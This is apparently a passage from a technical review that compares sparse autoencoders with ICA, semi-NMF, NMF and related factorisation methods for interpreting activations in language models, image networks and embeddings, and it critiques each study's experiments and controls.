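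Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have been trained with far more data and computation than ICA or semi-NMF. According to Liu and Han, Google DeepMind trained each Gemma Scope SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, and the whole project took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. Liu and Han fitted ICA to one million activations per layer, and Shafran and colleagues fitted semi-NMF to 200 sentences.

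### Sparse coding in BERT

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) factorised the activations of BERT, an early transformer trained to fill in missing words. They used Hoyer's non-negative sparse coding with a signed dictionary, which amounts to semi-NMF with an L1 penalty on the codes, and computed each code with an iterative solver. Their dictionary was usually overcomplete, so its size was closer to that of an SAE than to that of a compact factor model. The paper appeared two years before researchers began applying SAEs to language models in earnest.

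They learned one dictionary for all 12 layers, which let them follow a single unit through the network. At the input, one unit was active on the word "left" in all its senses. By layer 4, "left" was always a verb meaning "departed" in the unit's strongest examples. Yun and colleagues checked this on the Brown corpus, in which linguists had marked every word's part of speech. Using only this unit's activity, a classifier picked out the verb uses of "left" with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5%. A copy of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech scored 96.3%, and an older tagger scored 94.1%. This is impressive for one unit, though the classifier, unlike the taggers, only had to handle one word.

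Other units appeared deeper in the network. One responded to measurements with a conversion in brackets, such as inches followed by centimetres. This pattern accounted for none of the unit's top 200 examples at layer 6, 64.5% at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. Another seemed to detect strings of adjectives. Its activity was 9.5 on an enthusiastic music review, 8.2 when Yun and colleagues replaced the adjectives with negative ones, and 6.2 when they used neutral ones. The drop for neutral adjectives suggests that the unit also responded to emotive language, which the label "consecutive adjectives" leaves out.

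Yun and colleagues did not compare their dictionary with one from another factor model, or change BERT's activations to test whether the model used the units, but later studies did both.

### Semi-NMF on groups of neurons

Shafran and colleagues applied semi-NMF to the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small, with 100 to 400 units per layer. For data, they had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences about each of 20 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labeled SAE units.

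After every update, they kept only the largest 1% of entries in each dictionary column (5% for GPT-2) and set the rest to zero. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 MLP neurons, so each unit there combines about 143 of them. They did not limit the codes this way, so a token may use many units at once, unlike in an SAE.

Shafran and colleagues prefer sparse columns because sparsity ties each unit to particular parts of the model. An SAE's column can point anywhere, including in directions the layer never produces. Sparsity also seems to help with steering. When they relaxed it in Llama by keeping 5% or 10% of the entries, steering scores fell in every layer they tested.

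They also tried three ways of choosing the starting values. All three gave similar scores, but starting from k-means took less than half as many iterations as starting from random numbers. The three runs may still have found different units, despite their similar scores.

### Detection and steering

The detection test compared 100 semi-NMF units per layer with two kinds of SAE. The first were large public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, from which 100 units per layer were drawn at random. The second had only 100 units and were trained for the test on the same neurons and the same 200 sentences.

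More than 75% of the semi-NMF units had a positive concept detection score. The scores were better than those of the small SAEs and comparable to those of the public SAEs, which they sometimes exceeded. They varied a lot with depth. In Llama, the average fell from 2.99 in the first layer to 0.81 in layer 12 and 0.48 in the last layer. Since the score is a logarithm, these averages correspond to responses about 20, 2.2 and 1.6 times as strong for the concept as for neutral text. Using more units usually raised the scores, but in layer 12 of Gemma it lowered them.

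In the steering test, semi-NMF beat both kinds of SAE in every layer tested in Llama and Gemma. It also often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method. To build a difference-in-means vector, Shafran and colleagues averaged the activations over 72 sentences about a concept and subtracted the average over 72 neutral ones. They suggest that the resulting vector picks up unrelated concepts that happen to occur in the first set, whereas semi-NMF can assign those concepts to other units.

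Semi-NMF had higher steering scores than the alternatives, but all the methods scored low in absolute terms. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average for semi-NMF in Llama ranged from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in layer 23. A typical unit therefore either failed to bring out its concept clearly or made the text less fluent.

### How fair the comparison was

Semi-NMF had an easier task than the public SAEs because it only had to describe 200 clean sentences, each written to illustrate a concept. A random unit from a public SAE may respond to anything in billions of tokens of ordinary text, including patterns that are hard to put into words. Comparing average units also ignores the wider coverage of a large dictionary. If only a quarter of an SAE's 16,000 units are good, it still has 4,000 good units.

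The labels in the detection test also differed, because those for the public SAE units came from Neuronpedia, while Shafran and colleagues generated the semi-NMF labels with their own procedure. A vague label lowers the score even when the unit is good. This problem is smaller in the steering test, where labels for the later layers came from the vocabulary projection for every method. But those labels describe the words a vector should promote, and the test then measures whether it promotes them.

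The small SAEs had the same data and the same number of units as semi-NMF, and the researchers tried hard to train them well, evaluating 2,520 checkpoints from 252 training runs. But a weak sparsity penalty left the units active too often, and a strong one left many of them dead. Cunningham and colleagues had a similar problem with MLP neurons in 2023. In some of their dictionaries with twice as many units as neurons, fewer than half of the units were active enough to label. Shafran and colleagues' results are good evidence that semi-NMF is the better choice for a small data set, but an SAE with 100 units and 200 sentences is far from the setting SAEs were designed for.

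GPT-4o-mini wrote the training sentences, described the units and scored the steered text, so every stage depended on how it interprets concepts. Shafran and colleagues compared its scores with human scores on 50 examples and found a rank correlation of 0.8. This supports the scoring, but not the training sentences or the unit descriptions.

They did not test ICA or PCA, because earlier studies had found both worse than SAEs. They used at most 500 units and say that scaling to thousands would require more engineering. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe semi-NMF as competitive with SAEs in small evaluations but note that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited. Shafran and Geva co-wrote the survey, which makes its caution more credible.

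### Neurons shared by the days of the week

Each semi-NMF unit is a list of neurons, so one can check which neurons different units share. Shafran and colleagues did this for units that responded to the seven days of the week. All seven days shared a core set of neurons, and each day also had some of its own. Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the other days.

They then tested these groups in GPT-2 Large by amplifying them while the model continued the words "I think that". Amplifying the shared neurons raised the logits of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. (A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities.) A rise of 4.7 multiplies a token's probability relative to that of an unaffected token by about 110, and a rise of 6.0 by about 400. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's own logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered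 the other days' logits in 40 of 42 cases. In the two exceptions, both between adjacent days, Thursday's neurons slightly raised Wednesday's logit and Saturday's raised Sunday's.

The second result, for the day-specific neurons, is more convincing because it compares one day with another, so an equal rise in every logit cannot explain it. The published figures for the shared neurons cover only the seven day names and do not show whether the logits for words such as "table" or "river" rose as well. If every logit rose by the same amount, the model's predictions would not change.

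The researchers factorised the dictionary to find larger hierarchies. They treated its columns as data for a second semi-NMF with fewer units, and repeated the process. In GPT-2 Small, units for single days merged into units for parts of the week and then into one for days in general. SAEs show the opposite pattern, called feature splitting, in which one unit in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. Shafran and colleagues think splitting may reflect how the model builds specific concepts from shared neurons, rather than being a side effect of SAE training.

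They looked for the same structure more widely, using 873 sentences about objects and their parts. For each "parent" unit in the second factorisation, they amplified the parent and its "children" separately and recorded which tokens each promoted most. In Llama, the parent's 50 most promoted tokens included 46% of the tokens in its children's top tens, compared with 5% for randomly paired units. In Gemma, the figures were 37% and 0%.

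Shafran and colleagues' control is too weak to support their conclusion that the hierarchy is in the model and not an artefact of the method. The second factorisation fits the parents so that their weighted sums reproduce the children, which makes a parent's vector resemble its children's whatever the data. Running the whole procedure on shuffled activations would be a better control. This objection applies less to the weekday experiment, because there the researchers amplified groups of neurons directly.

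### Fitting ICA to a language model

ICA had a poor reputation in this field mainly because of a baseline that Cunningham and colleagues published in 2023. Liu and Han argue that the software was at fault, because Cunningham and colleagues used a standard implementation of the usual ICA algorithm, FastICA, that works badly on language model activations.

FastICA first centres the data and rescales them so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. This leaves only the rotation to choose, which factor analysis cannot determine. The algorithm adjusts the rotation step by step to make the codes less Gaussian, until no direction moves noticeably. In a language model, a few tokens have extremely large activations, which distort the rescaling. The algorithm also reports failure for a whole layer if one of the 768 directions keeps oscillating, even if the others have settled.

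Liu and Han made three changes. They divided every activation vector by its length, which removes the outliers but also discards any information in the length. If the usual stopping rule failed, they accepted a layer once 95% of its directions had settled, and flagged the remaining directions as unstable. If that failed too, they halved the number of units and tried again.

On a million activations from GPT-2 Small, the standard procedure succeeded in two of the 12 layers. Dividing by length raised this to eight, and adding the looser stopping rule raised it to ten. The looser rule without the division gave six. Most of the improvement therefore comes from better convergence, not from a lower standard for success.

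Liu and Han then measured how far the activations along each direction depart from a Gaussian, using excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian and large for heavy tails. ICA directions scored highest in all three models they studied (GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B), as expected, since ICA searches for such directions. The columns of public SAEs also scored well above random directions, which is more informative because SAE training does not aim at this. The two methods may be partly detecting the same structure.

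### Reading 150 ICA units

Liu and Han tested whether people can interpret the units by drawing 50 stable units at random from each model. Annotators looked at each unit's strongest examples, proposed a label, and wrote new sentences that should or should not activate it. They labelled 142 of the 150 units and were highly confident about 127. Just over a third of the 150 responded mainly to particular words, while others responded to phrases, sentence structure, the subject of a document or repetition of earlier text.

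The test sentences make the labels easier to check. A GPT-2 unit labelled "after" scored −22.4 on that word in "I went outside to play after I finished my homework". Replacing "after" with "when" changed the score to −1.0. The sign of an ICA unit is arbitrary, so only the size of the score matters. Another unit, labelled "gaming language", scored 21.5 on advice not to fight before a dragon appears, and 0.2 on a sentence of the same form about leaving before dinner.

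A second annotator then tested the 127 confident labels on new sentences, fully supporting 121 and partly supporting the other six. This is a stricter check than looking at top examples, but the annotator saw each label before testing it, which makes agreement more likely. The labels also cover only the side of each unit that has the strongest example. No one annotated SAE units by the same procedure, so the audit shows that most stable ICA units are readable, but not that they are more readable than SAE units.

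Liu and Han followed the word "bank" through a passage that ended by contrasting a bank that has counters and vaults with a bank of earth beside a river. Units for finance and investment were active on the final "bank", even though it means the riverside. GPT-2 processes text from left to right and had not yet reached "of earth", so the financial meaning was a reasonable interpretation at that point. An annotator who reads the whole sentence might wrongly count this as a mistake in the label.

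Liu and Han also measured how much preceding text each unit needs before it becomes active. The more strongly non-Gaussian a unit was, the less text it tended to need (rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50). Units that depend on one word or a short phrase have a few very large values and are easy to label from a handful of examples. Because ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions, it may favour local patterns over broad ones, as may any audit that rewards units for being easy to label.

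### Probing and removing ICA units

On sparse probing, ICA was competitive with the public SAEs in all three models. It consistently beat PCA and ITDA, a form of sparse coding that takes little compute. On one layer of Gemma, it also beat Matryoshka SAEs restricted to smaller dictionaries.

The comparison with PCA is the most revealing because ICA and PCA describe the same space when both use as many units as there are dimensions. ICA's advantage must then come almost entirely from choosing better axes, as with sport and politics in the Background section. So a dictionary does not need to be overcomplete to concentrate ordinary concepts in a few units. However, the data sets cover concepts such as news topics and professions, which are common enough for a small dictionary to include, so they provide little evidence about rare features.

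A "competitive" score may also hide real differences between methods. When Chanin tested sparse probing on artificial data with 16 units per classifier, almost every SAE was more than 99% accurate at detecting single features, but the average similarity between the SAEs' columns and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. At that setting, accuracy is too close to its maximum to show which of two good dictionaries is better.

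Liu and Han also used TPP, a test in which removing the units for one class should leave the other classes intact. ICA did better than the SAEs when Liu and Han removed a small or moderate number of units, but the SAEs caught up or overtook it when they removed many. One reason is dictionary size. ICA on Gemma has at most 2,304 units, or 4,608 if the positive and negative sides count separately. Removing 500 of the 4,608 deletes about 11% of the dictionary and is likely to damage other classes, whereas 500 units are about 3% of a 16,000-unit SAE.

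TPP is one of two measures that Chanin advises researchers to abandon. With 50 units removed, repeated runs on the same SAE gave an average score of 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for a single comparison to be meaningful. Liu and Han cite this criticism and advise against relying on TPP alone. They saw the same pattern in three models, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But finding it in several models does not address Chanin's other finding, that TPP scores with 50 or more units removed fall as an SAE is trained. ICA's advantage in editing a few units at a time is plausible, but it still needs to be tested by running the model on the edited activations.

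### How far ICA and SAEs overlap

For each ICA unit, Liu and Han found the SAE column with the most similar direction. Most matches were moderate. Among the 50 audited units from GPT-2, the best cosine similarity ranged from 0.10 to 0.75, with the median example at 0.44, and the other two models gave almost the same figures. By comparison, the closest of 32,000 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.15 to a given direction. The median ICA unit is thus closer to an SAE column than chance would explain, but the least similar units are not.

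Liu and Han also took the strongest example for each of nine of these units and checked whether the closest SAE unit was active on the same token. It was active for all six units with moderate or high similarity and inactive for the three with the lowest similarity.

Sometimes the comparison exposed a poor SAE label. Neuronpedia described one Gemma unit as "positive affirmations and encouragement", but the matching ICA unit had the label "female-centered narrative". Encouragement alone does not explain why the SAE unit's activity was 99.5 on a sentence about a woman who is passionate about books, travel and beauty, 77.0 when the sentence was about a man, and about 41 on one about a man who likes cars and football.

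All these matches go from ICA units to SAE units. To know whether a small dictionary can replace a large one, we would need to go the other way and measure the share of SAE units that have a counterpart in ICA. That share is probably low, since an SAE with 32,000 units for GPT-2 has more than 40 for every ICA unit. FastICA returns at most one unit per dimension, however well it converges. Liu and Han suggest trying versions of ICA that allow more units.

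They recommend ICA as a first look to help researchers decide where a larger dictionary is worth training, not as a replacement for SAEs. Barez and colleagues consider it an open question whether ICA is just a simple baseline or a method with a lot of unused potential. Neither study compared ICA with semi-NMF.

### Supervised baselines

All of these methods learn units without labels for what the units should represent. Researchers who already have a concept in mind and some labelled examples can find a direction for it directly, and this often works better than an SAE. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, tests steering and detection on a fixed list of concepts. SAEs steered worse than difference-in-means and worse than asking the model in the prompt to write about the concept. Linear probes detected the concepts better than SAEs, and PCA did worse than most methods,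 including SAEs.

In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about classification. According to Chanin's summary, ordinary logistic regression on the activations beat classifiers built on SAE units, even when labelled examples were scarce, some labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data. A good dictionary ought to help most in these conditions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported much the same result on a safety-relevant task.

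Semi-NMF often steered as well as difference-in-means, but that result does not answer this criticism, because the two experiments chose their concepts differently. *AxBench* sets the concepts in advance, and each method must find a direction for every one. Unsupervised methods do not all find the same concepts, so Shafran and colleagues started from the units and tested each on the concept in its own label. A dictionary of 100 units could do well on that test and still have no useful direction for most of the concepts in *AxBench*. The result shows that the directions semi-NMF finds are good ones, but not that it can find a direction for a concept chosen in advance.

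In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly defend SAEs against the results of *AxBench*. They found that SAEs can steer almost as well as LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of additional weights, if a supervised procedure selects and labels the units. So some of the SAEs' poor performance came from picking the wrong units or describing them badly, and the dictionaries contained better directions than *AxBench* had used. They also report that very sparse codes may not be essential for steering, which weakens one argument for preferring SAEs to semi-NMF. But selecting units this way requires labelled examples, so SAEs lose their main practical advantage over difference-in-means when the concept is known in advance. Barez and colleagues recommend supervised methods for known concepts and SAEs for open-ended exploration.

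Selecting units with labelled data can also mislead. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined SAE units that are much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Several earlier studies had interpreted such units as representing reasoning. Ma and colleagues inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each unit into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, this was enough to activate between 45% and 90% of the units.

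They argue that the L1 penalty makes this likely. Suppose that reasoning text always contributes a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", with strength 1 along one direction. The reasoning itself has a total strength of 1, but it varies from case to case and is spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, each with strength 0.1. A penalty that subtracts 0.2 from every weight leaves the cue at 0.8 and sets all the others to zero. The code then records the cue and none of the reasoning, even though the dictionary contains all the directions needed to represent both.

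A language model wrote counterexamples for the units that passed the first test. These were texts without reasoning that activated the unit, and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not activate it. No unit met the researchers' criteria for tracking reasoning itself. In a small steering experiment, amplifying such units barely changed the models' benchmark results.

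## Tests in image networks and embeddings

Researchers were applying NMF to image networks by 2018, years before SAEs became popular for language models. Many layers in image classifiers end in a ReLU, so their activations are non-negative and NMF can factorise them directly. Most comparisons of NMF with SAEs came later and used networks whose activations include negative values, which makes NMF harder to apply.

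### Heat maps, crops and importance

A convolutional network, the standard kind of image classifier in the 2010s, computes a vector at each position of a coarse grid laid over the picture. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-34, for example, has a 7 × 7 grid with 512 numbers at each position. Deep feature factorisation, which Edo Collins and colleagues published in 2018, applies NMF to these vectors, treating each position as a data point. With a 7 × 7 grid, each unit gets 49 weights per picture, one for each position. Enlarging this grid of weights to the size of the picture gives a heat map of where the unit is active.

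In 2021 Ruihan Zhang and colleagues used NMF in ICE, a method for explaining a classifier's decisions. CRAFT, published by Thomas Fel and colleagues in 2023, cuts the images of one class into crops, runs the crops through the network, and factorises the resulting activations. A person can interpret a factor by looking at the crops with the largest weights on it. CRAFT can also factorise again to split a broad factor into narrower ones.

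CRAFT uses a Sobol index to measure how much each unit matters to a prediction. The index is the share of the variation in an output that comes from one input. CRAFT varies the units' weights at random, rebuilds the activations, and records how the class score changes. Suppose the score is 3a + b, where a and b are the weights of two units and vary independently by the same amount. The variance of 3a is nine times that of b, so the first unit accounts for 90% of the variation and the second for 10%.

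### Units that preserve the classifier's predictions

NMF minimises the error in reconstructing the activations, but even a small error can greatly change the classifier's output. Suppose the true activations are (5, 0.2) and a factorisation reconstructs them as (5, 0), which loses less than 0.2% of their squared length. If the classifier's score for "rabbit" is 20 times the second number minus 2, the score falls from 2 to −2. With only two classes, the probability of "rabbit" drops from 88% to 12%.

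Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, therefore added the classifier's predictions to the objective. FACE minimises

½‖X − WH‖² + λ KL(p ‖ q)

where p is the classifier's distribution over classes for the original activations and q is its distribution for the reconstruction. The second term depends on the classifier, so Lee and Seung's multiplicative updates no longer apply. FACE takes gradient steps and sets negative entries to zero.

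They compared FACE with ICE and CRAFT on 10,000 correctly classified pictures from ten ImageNet classes, using 25 units per class. The deletion score is higher if accuracy falls quickly as the most important units are removed, and the insertion score is higher if accuracy recovers quickly as they are put back. The results for ResNet-34 were:

| Method | Error in activations | KL divergence | Insertion | Deletion |
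|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 |

ICE had the lowest error in reconstructing the activations but the worst result on every other measure. For train pictures from another data set, the classifier recognised only 40% of CRAFT's reconstructions, but all of FACE's. The methods also gave different explanations. For rabbits, CRAFT's most important unit showed heads, while FACE's showed fur on the body.

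These results support the claim that plain NMF can miss information a classifier needs. They are weaker evidence that the classifier relies on fur, because FACE's objective rewards preserving the classifier's predictions, and the insertion and deletion scores measure changes in the same classifier's predictions. FACE also fits each class separately, so a unit that only made the prediction "rabbit" more likely could score well without matching any visible part of a rabbit.

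Bhusal and colleagues also prove that the total difference between p and q is at most √(2 KL). For ResNet-34 on ImageNet, this gives an average difference of at most 0.66 for FACE and 0.69 for CRAFT. The largest possible difference is 2, so these bounds barely distinguish the two methods. They did not test whether people find FACE's units easier or harder to understand.

### Semi-NMF and SAEs on the same image network

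FACE works only with convolutional networks. Newer image networks are often transformers, whose activations can be negative, so researchers who want a factor model with non-negative codes usually use semi-NMF. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) compared semi-NMF with several SAEs on the last layer of DINOv2, an image transformer that represents each position with 768 numbers. Semi-NMF and each SAE had 6,144 units.

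Their own method, DUNE, splits existing neurons instead of learning a new dictionary. A neuron's input is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations. DUNE takes the cases that activate the neuron most, records how much each earlier neuron contributed, and groups cases with similar contributions. It then divides the incoming weights among the groups. For example, a neuron that computes 2 × fur + 3 × strings may respond to both dogs and violins. DUNE can replace it with one subunit that computes 2 × fur and another that computes 3 × strings. The subunits always add up to the original neuron.

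To measure readability, they showed three vision-language models two sets of pictures: the nine that most activated a unit from one method, and the nine that most activated a unit from another. Each model picked the more coherent set, and the majority vote decided the winner. For a second measure, they chose one concept for each unit and computed the correlation between the concept's presence and the unit's activity across all the test pictures. The table gives selected results for DINOv2, except in the third column, which gives results of the coherence test on another transformer, trained on ImageNet-21k.

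| Method | Coherence wins, DINOv2 | Coherence wins, ImageNet-21k | Correlation with one concept | Variance explained | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 43% | 40% | 0.10 | 100% | 84.3% |
| PCA | 54% | 42% | 0.14 | 84% | 81.8% |
| Semi-NMF | 78% | 47% | 0.26 | 57% | 78.3% |
| TopK SAE | 47% | 55% | 0.27 | 89% | 82.2% |
| Archetypal SAE | 56% | 63% | 0.33 | 85% | 81.3% |
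| Matching-pursuit SAE | 57% | 59% | 0.32 | 90% | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 67% | 79% | 0.34 | 100% | 84.3% |

Semi-NMF had by far the highest coherence score on DINOv2 but scored below most of the SAEs on the other network. The coherence test uses only the nine images that activate each unit most strongly. On the measure that used all the images, semi-NMF was about level with the TopK SAE and behind the archetypal and matching-pursuit SAEs. Its units seem to have clear top examples but respond less predictably to other images.

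The 43% of variance that semi-NMF left unexplained must come from the fitting procedure or its settings, rather than the model itself. Gillis and Kumar's construction shows that 769 units are enough to fit any data in 768 dimensions perfectly, and semi-NMF had eight times as many. The same reasoning applies to semi-NMF's poor reconstruction in Fel and colleagues' earlier test on DINOv2. However, a better fit would not necessarily give more readable units.

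The relevant evidence for DUNE's units is the coherence and correlation results, which are strong on both networks. Perfect reconstruction doesn't show that the units are good, because dividing the weights at random would also preserve the sum. DUNE's codes are dense and partly negative, so a reader can't describe a picture by listing a few active units. Different neurons may also produce subunits for the same concept.

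### What shifting does to NMF

A researcher can also apply ordinary NMF to signed data by first adding a constant to each coordinate, usually just enough to make its smallest value zero. This makes the data non-negative, as NMF requires, but weakens the argument for interpreting the units as parts.

A pure sport article at (3, 0) and a pure politics article at (0, 3) force the columns of an exact NMF to lie along the axes. If the collection also contains one outlier at (−10, −10), making the data non-negative by shifting means adding 10 to every coordinate. The two articles become (13, 10) and (10, 13), both within 8 degrees of the diagonal. Any column between the horizontal axis and the first article, paired with any column between the second article and the vertical axis, then fits both articles exactly, so non-negativity no longer identifies the dictionary.

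The shift also removes the original zeros. With the original axes as the dictionary, the sport article's code changes from (3, 0) to (13, 10), so the article appears to contain a lot of politics. A zero in the shifted data means that a coordinate has its lowest value in the whole data set, not that something is absent. NMF also has to use some of its units to reproduce the constant.

Ding and colleagues had found that shifting the data lowered accuracy on two data sets. Two studies from 2026 used shifted NMF as a baseline for SAEs, but neither included semi-NMF, a comparison that would have shown how much of NMF's weakness came from the shift.

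### Satellite embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes to summarise its input. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) studied two public collections of embeddings that describe each 10-metre square of land, AlphaEarth with 64 numbers and Tessera with 128. They trained SAEs with 1,024 units, of which about 16 were active per square, and compared them with PCA, ICA and shifted NMF. As a control, they also trained the encoder of an SAE whose dictionary was random and fixed, as Korznikov and colleagues had done with language models.

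PCA, ICA and NMF had 16 units each in the reconstruction test and as many units as the embedding has dimensions in the class-detection test. The class-detection test measured how many classes from published maps, such as cropland or lakes, at least one unit could detect. A unit detected a class if it ranked a random square of that class above a random square outside the class at least 65% of the time, or below it at least 65% of the time.

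| Method | Variance explained, AlphaEarth | Variance explained, Tessera | Classes detected, AlphaEarth | Classes detected, Tessera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.70 | 0.52 | 143 | 123 |
| ICA | 0.70 | 0.52 | 128 | 94 |
| Shifted NMF | 0.68 | 0.50 | 114 | 122 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.97 | 0.92 | 116 | 80 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.97 | 0.91 | 126 | 98 |
| SAE with random dictionary | 0.78 | 0.53 | 110 | – |

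The SAEs reconstructed the embeddings far better, partly because they could use a different 16 units for each square, whereas the other three methods had to use the same 16 everywhere. When Benson and colleagues instead kept PCA's 16 largest coefficients for each square, PCA explained 0.88 of the variance on AlphaEarth and 0.72 on Tessera, which closed 67% and 50% of the gap to the BatchTopK SAE.

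The reconstruction test can't distinguish ICA from PCA, because FastICA reduces the data to the first 16 principal components and then only changes the axes. It is also a weak test of NMF, because the NMF codes for new squares were least-squares coefficients, apparently with no requirement that they be non-negative.

The SAEs also had no advantage in detecting map classes. On AlphaEarth, the raw embedding values detected 147 classes, more than any method in the table. On Tessera, shifted NMF detected more classes than either SAE, using an eighth as many units.

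The SAE units looked much more specific, but sparsity alone explains most of this. On AlphaEarth, a typical raw number was related to 12 of 20 broad groups of classes and a typical principal component to nine, while 88% of the active Matryoshka units were related to at most one. However, that 88% includes the 80% that were related to none, and the random dictionary had 89% related to at most one. If a unit is active on a share s of a class's squares and nowhere else, it ranks a square of that class above one outside it with probability 0.5 + s/2, counting ties as half. To reach 65%, it must be active on 30% of the class, but the average unit is active on only 1.6% of all squares. A very sparse unit therefore seldom counts as related to anything, whether or not it has a clear meaning.

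Six units carried 40% of the total squared activity in the Matryoshka SAE's code, and their directions resembled those of the leading principal components. Because an SAE code cannot be negative, each unit covered only one end of a component and was active mainly in one part of the world. A type of vegetation that grows on several continents may therefore be split among several units, each partly encoding location.

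### User embeddings

Companies that recommend products use embeddings to summarise what each customer has bought or watched. In *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026) first tested the methods on artificial customers, whose true features were known. They defined 75 interests, such as owning a dog or baking, and gave each of 100,000 customers two to six of them. A language model wrote matching purchase histories. The researchers then averaged text embeddings of the products and projected the averages down to between 16 and 128 dimensions.

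Shifted NMF did worse than the other classical methods at every size, and Kozaczuk and colleagues left it out of their tests on real customers. One of their measures put it at a particular disadvantage. They counted an interest as recovered if some dictionary column had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its true direction. After a random projection, about half of a direction's squared length typically lies in negative entries. Because NMF columns have no negative entries, their similarity to such a direction can be at most about √0.5, or 0.71, so even the best possible column would barely pass.

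They also trained a transformer on the purchase histories and repeated the test on its 256-dimensional embeddings. The second column of the table gives the average cosine similarity between each customer's code and their true mixture of interests. For the third column, they matched each unit to one interest and took the median correlation.

| Method | Match with true mixtures | Correlation of single units | Interests recovered |
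|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.58 | 0.28 | 97% |
| SAE, similar units merged | 0.54 | 0.54 | 95% |
| ICA | 0.53 | 0.62 | 59% |
| K-means | 0.45 | 0.30 | 52% |
| PCA | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0% |

The SAE found nearly all the directions but split interests among several units, so a typical unit tracked its interest less well than an ICA unit did. Merging units with similar directions removed much of this disadvantage. The artificial data probably helped ICA, because the interests were chosen almost independently, as ICA assumes. The data also suited the SAE, because each customer was a sparse, non-negative sum of interests.

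On real data, a language model named the units, picked those relevant to a request such as "coffee enthusiasts", and ranked customers by their activity on those units. The measure was lift, the share of true matches among the top-ranked customers divided by their share among all customers. For 5,027 Amazon shoppers in the United States, the SAE had a lift of 1.93 on six product interests, ICA 1.86 and k-means 1.85. On two life events, becoming a parent and moving house, the SAE had a lift of 5.30, ICA 4.75 and k-means 4.29. ICA came close to the SAE with only 128 units, the most it could have, compared with the SAE's 512.

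Part of the SAE's lead depended on how the units were named. When a different language model named them in one run, the SAE's lead over ICA on life events shrank from 0.32 to about 0.03. On film ratings from the MovieLens data set, k-means came closest to the SAE. With embeddings from one recommender, k-means had a lift of 2.16 and the SAE 2.53. With embeddings from another, k-means had 2.41 and the SAE 2.38. Neither difference was statistically significant. ICA scored 1.99 and 2.08. However, the SAE gave a score to 98% of the people who matched a request, compared with 81% to 85% for k-means.

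### Building non-negativity into training

Researchers can train a network to produce non-negative activations instead of shifting its activations after training. This works particularly well with contrastive learning, which trains a network to give matching inputs similar vectors. CLIP, the best-known example, has an image encoder and a text encoder, and learns from pictures paired with their captions.

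Let f(x) be the vector for image x and g(y) the vector for caption y. One form of the contrastive loss, known as spectral, is

L = −2 Σ P(x, y) f(x)·g(y) + Σ P(x)P(y) (f(x)·g(y))²

where P(x, y) is the probability that the image and caption occur as a pair, and P(x) and P(y) are their separate probabilities. The first term rewards similar vectors for true pairs, and the second penalises large dot products between images and captions in general. Adding a constant that does not depend on the network turns L into a sum of squares:

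Σ [ P(x, y) / √(P(x)P(y)) − √(P(x)P(y)) f(x)·g(y) ]²

This is the squared error of a matrix factorisation. The matrix has a row for every image and a column for every caption, and each entry measures how often that image and caption occur together. The two factors contain the image vectors and the caption vectors, each scaled by the square root of the probability of its image or caption.

Jeff HaoChen and colleagues established this link between contrastive learning and matrix factorisation. In 2024 Yifei Wang and colleagues proved that if the vectors must also be non-negative, the problem becomes NMF. The data need no shift here because the table's entries are never negative, and an entry of zero means that an image and a caption never occur together. Non-negativity also rules out most rotations of the vectors, which would leave an ordinary contrastive loss unchanged.

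*Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea at scale by adding a ReLU after CLIP's final layer and widening that layer by a factor of 72, to 55,296 units. In small trials, the ReLU without the extra width lowered accuracy. An L1 penalty or a TopK rule during training also gave worse accuracy than the ReLU, possibly because they forced the codes to be sparse from the start. CLIP normally uses a different loss from the spectral one, so the equivalence with NMF motivates the design but does not describe it exactly.

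Two sparse models and an ordinary one were trained on 2.2 billion image–text pairs. The models were tested on classifying pictures without training on the classes, and on finding the right picture for a caption.

| Model | Units active | Average accuracy, six general tests | Average accuracy, six fine-grained tests | Correct picture ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100% | 75.1% | 80.4% | 45.5% |
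| Sparse CLIP | 0.66% | 75.6% | 81.0% | 43.7% |
| Sparser version | 0.47% | 75.1% | 79.9% | 41.8% |

Sparsity barely hurt classification, but it made the models worse at matching pictures with captions. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse models mostly encode the main subject of a picture, whereas captions often mention several things.

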